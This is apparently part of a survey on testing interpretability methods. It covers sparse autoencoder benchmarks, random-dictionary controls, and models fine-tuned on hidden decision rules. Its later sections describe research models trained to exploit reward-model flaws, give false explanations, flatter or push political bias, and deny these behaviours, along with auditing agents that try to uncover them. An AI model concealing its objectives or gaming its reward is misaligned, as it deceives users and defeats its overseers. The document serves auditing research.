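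The semantic sense is that the neurons have clear meanings. The evidence is that a language model can predict when they fire, which is a general test of explanations. This test can show that a description fits a neuron's activity, but not that the rest of the network uses the neuron for what the description says. Nobody wrote a program for this model, so there is no independent statement of what "loud noise" does in it. Also, only the MLPs contain known units, since the attention heads are ordinary.

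Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. Its weights partly resembled a blend of theirs, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60. Researchers can therefore compare a more natural layer with a readable original. However, the training rewarded only matching outputs, and the compressed sorting network shows that a network can keep the right outputs while changing how it represents the steps.

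## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic features and against random dictionaries

The correct answer was known for the sparse transformer because its design fixes how each layer builds its output. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find, or even whether there is a single correct set. Some researchers therefore invent features, generate artificial activations from them and check whether an SAE recovers the features. Others use real activations and compare the SAE with a null model, in which part of the SAE or the whole language model is random.

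### How the designs differ

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector h as ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b. This step is the decoder, which holds the directions dⱼ. The encoder decides when each direction is active and how strongly, by calculating the coefficients

c = σ(Wh + a)

The function σ makes most coefficients zero, and the common designs differ mainly in how they do this.

- ReLU leaves most of this work to the penalty λ(c₁ + c₂ + …).
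- TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation vector.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so some activation vectors get more than k and others fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction and sets anything below it to zero.
- Matryoshka must also rebuild h from only the first few directions, then from a longer stretch, and so on, which pushes general concepts to the front of the dictionary.

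SAE designers assume superposition, so they expect h to be a sum of a few true features from a set much larger than the number of dimensions. They hope the learned directions will match those features. Training only compares ĥ with h, so it doesn't directly test whether they do.

### The usual scores on real models

The standard collection of tests is SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and others published in 2025. Four kinds of score matter most here.

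The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖². It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation.

Automatic interpretability applies the same test to SAE directions as was used on the sparse transformer's neurons. A language model is given a short description of a direction and has to predict the direction's activity on new texts. If half of the texts activate the direction, random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

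Sparse probing picks the one or few directions whose activity differs most between texts with and without a labelled property, such as positive sentiment. It then measures how well a simple probe predicts the label from those directions alone.

The RAVEL test measures causal editing. Researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask to select which coefficients to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5.

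### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on synthetic activations. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, and made each activation by summing about 20 of them with random strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active ones, so a perfect solution was possible. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

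In the simpler version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The features were recoverable, since TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as researchers believe they are in language models. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent.

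This can happen because 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. For any vector, the nearest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of the vector's squared length. Doing this 20 times would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8 per cent. The estimate is optimistic, since it treats each remainder as a new random vector and most SAEs have to choose all their directions at once. But it shows that 20 wrong directions can rebuild an activation fairly well if the dictionary is large enough.

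Training also does little to make an SAE learn rare features. In the second version, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the rarer half account for less than 1 per cent. An SAE could miss that entire half and lose almost no explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues did find that nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

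They suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of features used for each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found in a separate synthetic test that TopK's directions were the closest to the true ones, with cosine similarities above 0.9, while other designs got worse as the number of features grew. Even so, TopK's precision and recall at identifying which features were present were only about 0.5.

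### Dictionaries that could hardly learn

For the second part of their study, Korznikov and colleagues moved to real activations, mostly from the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 directions alongside three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random rule for when each direction is active, apart from the threshold, and the directions learn.
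- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

In the headline results, trained SAEs score close to the baselines, with 0.90 against 0.87 on interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on editing. If these scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's features, the trained SAEs should score much higher than the baselines. The table gives the averages over three runs for BatchTopK with 160 active directions.

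| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one direction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder nearly matched it on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Training also looks better in the paper's significance tests than in its summary. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

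Some of the ties on editing mean very little. At the later Gemma layer, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. An edit that changes nothing would score about the same, so the test wasn't working for any version at that layer. At the middle layer, the trained SAE reached 0.720, but the frozen decoder's 0.554 was only slightly above the no-change score.

The baselines are also only partly random. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a direction is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder learns freely in two of the three baselines. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of the directions scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

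The soft-frozen decoder has more room than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. Let w₀ be a direction's random starting point. Training may move it to

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6v

where v is any unit vector at right angles to w₀. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a given feature is almost at right angles to nearly every random direction, so v can be very close to that feature. The result has a cosine of about 0.6 with it, whereas the best of 73,728 purely random directions would manage about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a soft-frozen direction being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but a direction can learn a lot about a feature without matching it exactly.

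Tightening the limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a similarity to a new feature of only about 0.3, lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. The looser limit therefore explains part of the soft-frozen decoder's success, but probably not most of it. A more general explanation is that these tests choose from tens of thousands of directions. One of them is likely to track sentiment by chance, and a trained mask can combine many poor directions into a decent edit.

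The comparison is strong evidence against using the scores to certify SAEs, because an SAE can score 0.87 with directions that training could barely change. A score of 0.90 therefore can't show that the directions are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong either. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

TopK's trained and frozen versions also scored similarly on Gemma, and the paper takes this as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setting. But the paper had just shown that these scores are poor at detecting recovery, so they can't establish whether TopK recovers Gemma's features.

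### Randomising the language model instead

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network being explained instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In one kind of copy, the vectors that represent words were random too. A language model then described 100 directions from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted the directions' activity.

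The scores for trained and random networks were often close, especially in the largest model. As a control, the researchers also gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so two occurrences of "dog" no longer shared the same one. Scores then fell to about chance. An SAE can evidently find describable features in a random network as long as each word is represented consistently, much as a probe had been able to learn sentiment from the words in random BERT networks.

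A short calculation shows why scrambling doesn't destroy this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and only a few entries of z are non-zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix R, then

Rx = (RD)z

The output is still a sum of a few directions, now the columns of RD, with the same features active. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can preserve this structure or even increase it. They don't claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

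They also found a measure that does separate the networks. For each direction, let pₜ be the share of its activity that falls on word-piece t, and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A direction that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight word-pieces has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as directions increasingly responded to something more general, while in the random models it stayed low because directions mostly picked out single words. High entropy doesn't prove that a direction represents a meaningful concept, though, because the control with fresh random vectors had high entropy throughout.

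Earlier, in 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random transformers with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and others had earlier found that SAEs were much better at extracting the state of a chess game from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that words are a special case, because a rare word usually has its own meaning, while a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to any rare symbol in the input.

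Korznikov and colleagues list the result on random transformers under "spurious features", which goes further than the evidence. A direction that is active on "dog" in a random network correctly describes something in the network, even though training did not produce it. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the direction's high score as a sign of learned computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes a similar reply to the randomisation studies in general. It argues that when a score does not depend on the learned directions, this is evidence about the score and does not resolve questions about the trained model's features.

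### Tasks where training the dictionary matters

Researchers have since started using random dictionaries as a control, with mixed results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had undergone fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples. The signal was about 16 standard deviations from what random variation would produce. When the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions, the signal was just as strong, so they dropped the idea of calling it an SAE signature, though they tried only one random dictionary.

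*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, matching corresponding items in collections such as formal mathematics and knowledge graphs. The researchers decided beforehand to reinterpret their result if a random dictionary did about as well, but the trained SAE won 16 of 17 comparisons and tied the other. On formal mathematics it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's plain activations.

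Training therefore gives an SAE something that random directions lack, at least for this task, but this doesn't show that the learned directions are the ones the model uses. If they were, we might expect two training runs to agree. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the same SAE trained twice on the same data can produce different concepts, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) put the overlap at roughly 30 per cent. Both runs could still be correct, since a model may have far more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run could find a different selection of them. But the low overlap makes it hard to treat any one dictionary as the list of a model's features.

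A more direct test is to switch a direction off by subtracting cⱼdⱼ from the activation, then measure how much the model's next-word predictions change. Researchers usually measure this at the word where the direction is most active, but Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the SAE itself determines which word that is. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same random start, changing one setting each time, so that each numbered direction began the same in all six. Any two SAEs had the same most active word for only 13.9 per cent of the directions. When each SAE was tested at the words where its own directions were most active, disagreement between the SAEs about particular directions made up 7.6 per cent of the variance in the measured effects. Testing them all at the same words reduced this to about zero. A comparison of a trained and a random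 dictionary could go wrong in the same way, by testing the two at different words.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, set out to make synthetic activations that look more like a language model's. Their standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and generates each activation in four steps:

1. Decide which features are present. The commonest is present about 40 per cent of the time and the rarest about 0.05 per cent, and some tend to occur together.
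2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. "Golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and "dog" only if "animal" is. If two features that exclude each other are both present, such as "dog" and "bird", remove one at random.
3. Give each remaining feature a random strength, with a child's strength depending on its parent's.
4. Add up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, along with a constant.

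About 34 features are present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the SAEs only 4,096 directions, a quarter of the number needed, because they think real SAEs always have fewer directions than the model has features.

The main recovery score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the average absolute cosine similarity between learned directions and true features, after matching them one-to-one to make the total similarity as high as possible. A second score, F1, measures how well each direction's activity matches the presence of its feature. Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations and its direction is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9), or about 0.82.

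The hierarchy can lead an SAE to learn the wrong directions. Let "animal" be the direction (1, 0) and "dog" be (0, 1), so a cat produces the activation (1, 0) and a dog produces (1, 1). An SAE with the two true directions uses both to represent a dog, with coefficients that sum to 2. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 uses only the second, with a coefficient of about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the second SAE, whose "dog" direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true one. Its "animal" direction is also inactive whenever the animal is a dog. Researchers call this absorption, and it would be a serious fault in a direction used as an alarm.

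No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both recovery scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. Ordinary probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was easy to extract. Matching Pursuit, which picks directions one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, making them overlap more, its explained variance rose and its recovery fell. This is not surprising, because Matching Pursuit follows almost the same procedure as the calculation above with 20 wrong directions.

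### Two synthetic tests compared

Both studies find that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, but their data differ in ways that affect how much each result means.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Directions in the SAE | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Features present at a time | about 20 | about 34 |
| Relations between features | independent | correlated, partly hierarchical |
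| Typical cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe their test as simplified and argue that realistic correlations would only make it harder. They chose 32 features per dimension to match the size of real SAEs. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would produce an overlap of 0.15, the same as their own figure. An overlap of 0.36 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would require more than 10⁶⁰ features. The smaller test's independent features make it easier than a language model, but their greater overlap makes it far harder, so its three failures are weaker evidence about real SAEs than they first appear.

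Three designs appear in both studies: BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, which allows a direct comparison. Their recovery score is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
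|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka ranks last in this table, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best on the same data. Their experiments did not include TopK, which ranks first here. Reconstruction and recovery also rise together almost perfectly in this table, whereas in the original study the best design for recovery was one of the worst at reconstruction.

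The scores differ in that MCC allows each feature only one partner, but that seems unlikely to explain a change from first place to last. The training settings are a more likely explanation. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their smaller test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and added a training term to Matryoshka to revive directions that were almost never active. Knowing the true features makes it possible to measure how well a particular SAE did, but not to tell whether its design or its settings caused a poor result.

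### Whether SynthSAEBench predicts results on real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a lower bound, so that a design which fails on it has little hope on a language model, an inference that needs the transfer premise as much as the similar claim for InterpBench did. They also offer evidence for the premise, which few builders of test models do. Five patterns that other researchers had seen on language models reappeared in the synthetic data:

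- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on SAEBench.
- Ordinary probes beat SAE directions at detecting labelled concepts.
- Allowing more active directions raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

They conclude from this that performance on the benchmark carries over to real SAEs, but nobody measured recovery on the language models. The first two patterns compare recovery on synthetic data with SAEBench scores on real data, and the last depends on similar scores. If random dictionaries can come close to trained ones on several of those scores, agreement with them is weak evidence that the benchmark tracks recovery in real models. The third pattern is the most solid, because predicting a human label has known answers whatever the model's features are. It shows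 that SAEs make poor detectors in both settings, but the reasons could differ.

Agreement is still some evidence, since the patterns might not have appeared, but it would be stronger evidence if the benchmark's settings had some independent support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly these are correlated or how deep the hierarchy goes. They varied several of these settings, and Matryoshka still led in recovery in most cases. They also acknowledge that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

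In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check the SAEBench scores, building synthetic versions of three tests and comparing the results with true feature recovery for 35 SAEs.

Sparse probing agreed fairly well with MCC. On one group of tasks with 16 directions, their rank correlation was 0.82. On the easiest tasks, however, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two other tests performed badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biased data, such as data with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the directions linked to gender. On this test, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation switches off directions that matter for one class and checks whether probes for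 other classes still work. Its correlation with MCC was −0.03 at the usual setting.

Together, the two papers justify the benchmark by its agreement with SAEBench and then use the benchmark to reject parts of SAEBench. This is again the circularity in the problem of the criterion. Using each benchmark to correct the other can be reasonable, but it needs some evidence independent of both.

Chanin reports that on real SAEs trained on Gemma, the scores for both rejected tests fell as training went on when 500 directions were switched off, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. This check doesn't use the synthetic data, but it assumes that more training brings an SAE closer to the model's features, and the frozen dictionaries put that assumption in doubt. Chanin also reran the tests on one fixed Gemma SAE and found that, when the probe uses one direction, two single-run probing scores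 must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The 0.029 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs.

Chanin could not compare automatic interpretability or RAVEL with true recovery in this way. Automatic interpretability needs texts that a language model can describe, and RAVEL requires editing a language model. A synthetic feature is only a direction with a number, so it has no meaning that a description could match.

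## Language models trained to follow a hidden rule

Researchers can train an ordinary language model to follow a rule they choose, then check whether a tool helps someone who doesn't know the rule to predict the model's decisions. This tests whether the tool helps people understand what a language model does, which a benchmark of synthetic features cannot show. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 720 models.

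Each model is a copy of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned to answer yes or no to one kind of question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system breaks policy. Every input has ten fields, five with two possible values and five numerical. For a car, they include brand, colour, price and fuel economy. The hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next test and the last result gives the answer. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields, where d is between 1 and 4. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95 per cent of new inputs.

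### One rule and ten examples

An AI agent sees a model's decisions on ten random inputs and, in most versions of the test, one tool's output for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it thinks the model is following, and GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

One of the models uses only a car's fuel economy to decide whether to recommend it. The agent saw these ten cars, sorted here by mpg, with eight other fields for each.

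| mpg | 25 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2009 | 2018 | 2006 | 2009 | 2014 | 2014 | 2002 | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Decision | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

A rule based on the year, "yes up to 2009", fits eight of the ten examples. The tool's average scores were 20.7 for fuel economy, 9.8 for horsepower and 7.0 for year. The agent, an improved version that also saw a list of simple candidate rules, chose "yes if mpg is at most 32" and correctly predicted 97 per cent of the other decisions. Any cut-off from 30 to 34 mpg fits the examples, so the exact value can't be determined from them. If the true cut-off were 34, the agent's rule would be wrong only for cars with 33 or 34 mpg, which is 2 of the 51 possible values.

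Rules with more fields are much harder to identify. Another model used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and the tool correctly gave these three the highest scores. But GPT-5.1 left out horsepower, proposing "yes if white with front-wheel drive", and the predictions were right 75 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the predictions therefore depends on the agent as well as the tool.

### When asking would have done as well

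If prompting a model is enough to reveal its hidden rule, a tool that helps an agent find the rule looks useful even though nobody needed to examine the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means getting information out of a model by prompting it.

They controlled for it by training models to explain themselves in different ways. In their example, a model answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A model trained to be truthful gives those reasons. A model trained to mislead gives the same answer but cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score, which come from a second decision tree that shares no fields with the one that determines the answer. Other models learned only to answer yes or no. To test how much an agent could learn by asking the model for its reasons,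 they gave one agent the model's continuations of "yes, because" or "no, because" but no tool output.

The paper also proves a limit on what a tool can add. Write D for the ten known decisions, V for the model's explanation, W for the tool's output, X for a new input and Y for the model's decision on it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets as well as X. Then

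0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that the tool's output gives about the decision to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the explanation states the whole rule, then V and X already determine Y, so the information is zero and no tool can improve the best prediction. If the tool supplied 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it could raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

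The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the likelier answer. If the probability of "yes" is η, this predictor is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. Seeing W can therefore raise its accuracy by at most the average amount by which W shifts η. Pinsker's inequality limits that shift in terms of the information.

This limit applies to an ideal predictor. GPT-5.1 is not ideal, so a tool might also help it by revealing something it could have worked out from the ten decisions.

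### What the tools added

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of about two points either way. Relevance patching (RelP) scores each field's effect on the answer using a modified gradient. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing follows chains of learned directions from the input to the answer.

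| Given to the agent besides ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

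The middle column shows why the confounder matters. A study that used only truthful models and never asked them anything would find that relevance patching gained 6.4 points, but would miss that asking gained 8.8. Relevance patching still gained 4.7 points when the models gave no explanation and 3.7 when they gave a false one, while asking helped little or did harm.

The tools that don't rely mainly on gradients added almost nothing. Agents with these tools came within a point of the agent without a tool in 10 of 12 comparisons, counting a fourth tool that compares activations with word vectors. In the other two, the agent with circuit tracing did 1.7 and 2.3 points worse. Trying five ways of selecting directions from the sparse autoencoders made little difference.

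Some of the gain from gradients may be available without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions and predicts by majority vote among them. It scored 77.1 per cent on models without explanations, close to the 77.9 for gradients, and 78.5 on models with false ones, almost as high as relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage because it was designed for rules that are trees, but its success suggests that GPT-5.1 could have got more from the examples.

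The evidence for relevance patching is stronger when the agent is scored only on naming the right fields. On models without explanations, the agent's F1 was 78.4 per cent with relevance patching and 61.6 with no tool, while the voting program's was 68.0. But naming the right fields doesn't always lead to good predictions. On trees of depth 4, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8. A tree of that depth has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them.

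Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the method. It tested 78 versions in about 25 hours. The best reached 82.7 per cent on the car models, compared with 80.7 for relevance patching, and gained about a point on the other questions. The agent tried sparse autoencoders, attention weights and probes, but found no new source of information inside the models.

### Whether a field matters or only appears

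To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, which value the field had, and whether the field was in the hidden rule. For relevance patching, the choice of field accounted for 3 per cent of the variation, its value for 2 per cent, and whether it was in the rule for 56 per cent. For the logit lens, the corresponding figures were 47, 0.2 and 2 per cent.

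The average scores for three of the fields show what this means in practice.

| Field | RelP, not in rule | RelP, in rule | Logit lens, not in rule | Logit lens, in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.8 | 10.0 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Condition | 2.5 | 9.0 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| Drivetrain | 3.9 | 14.0 | −8.5 | −8.3 |

The logit lens scores drivetrain far below colour even when the model uses drivetrain and ignores colour. The score mostly reflects how readily the model produces the word "colour". Relevance patching gives every field a much higher score when the rule includes that field than when it doesn't.

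The sparse autoencoders had a similar problem. A direction labelled as referring to the BMW brand is active when the car is a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. Even a correct label therefore does not show that the model uses the brand to decide, just as an accurate probe for tense shows only that a network represents tense.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for the logit lens. Researchers had trained the sparse autoencoders on the original Gemma, which had no hidden rules. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by counting active directions whose descriptions mentioned it. The failure could therefore come from the learned directions, their descriptions or the change to the model. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the models closer to the original, didn't help.

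### What the planted rule leaves open

Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store decision trees. Several mechanisms could produce the answers that the planted rule requires. Suppose the rule is "yes if the car is used and has all-wheel drive", and let u be 1 if the car is used and a be 1 if it has all-wheel drive, with each 0 otherwise. A network could check u and then a, or it could add them and check whether the total is above 1.5. Both methods give the same answer for every car, so we can't tell from the planted rule which one a tool should report.

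The known answer is therefore about which inputs matter, as with a planted clue in an image. Even this is defined by behaviour, because a field counts as relevant if changing it at random alters the output more than 1 per cent of the time. Gradients measure something very similar, which gave them an advantage here, as it did on the synthetic tables, where a feature's importance was defined by a small change in its value. Circuit tracing also makes claims about the steps between input and output. Its low score shows that these claims didn't help GPT-5.1 predict decisions, but doesn't show whether they were true.

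The fields are also easy to score because each appears as separate words in the input. A rule about the tone of a message would be harder to locate. And the agent had to work with ten inputs it hadn't chosen. An auditor who could choose them might change only a car's mpg and see whether the decision changed. Zhong and colleagues list the fixed inputs among their limitations, though without some such restriction they could not have separated the value of the tools from the value of asking more questions.

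They argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. That is plausible for finding relevant inputs, but less convincing for a tool designed to describe mechanisms, or for a sparse autoencoder that would have worked better if trained on the modified model.

### A model with a hidden objective

Real auditors don't get a list of ten fields, one of which may hold the answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a more open-ended test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, who later audited a version of this model, describe its training in two stages:

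1. The model read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.
2. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences in its answers while concealing why.

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams of people who did not know what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. This shows that an audit can work, but it gives little evidence about how well any single tool works. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier audits depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the invented study.

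Researchers can't repeat the test with people who already know the answer, so they have since used AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same problem 13 per cent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in that work succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may have mainly helped agents search for the incriminating documents, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know to include in the autoencoder's training data.

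The answer key is also not fully certain. Researchers know exactly how they trained the model, but calling what it learned an "objective" is an interpretation, for the same reasons that made deception hard to label.

### AuditBench

*AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that audits of a handful of models can't separate a good tool from one that happens to suit the way those models were built. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

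Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations that displayed it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess to it. In the weaker version of this training, the models imitated answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did, which is some evidence that the training had implanted it.

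An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess to be right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone.

The most useful additions were ways of prompting the model rather than examining its internals. One makes the model continue plain text outside the conversation format, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first words of its answer. None of these helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself. When a second language model generated many varied prompts, success rose to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent respectively.

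Tools that read or alter activations helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these, the tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they reduced it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which adds a direction meant to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

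A sparse autoencoder helped in one case, where the model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which revealed directions related to regulation and governance. However, this was one of 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so the result may overstate the autoencoder's benefit. The agent found the behaviour in 15 runs when the prompts were generated automatically and the first words of the model's answer were supplied.

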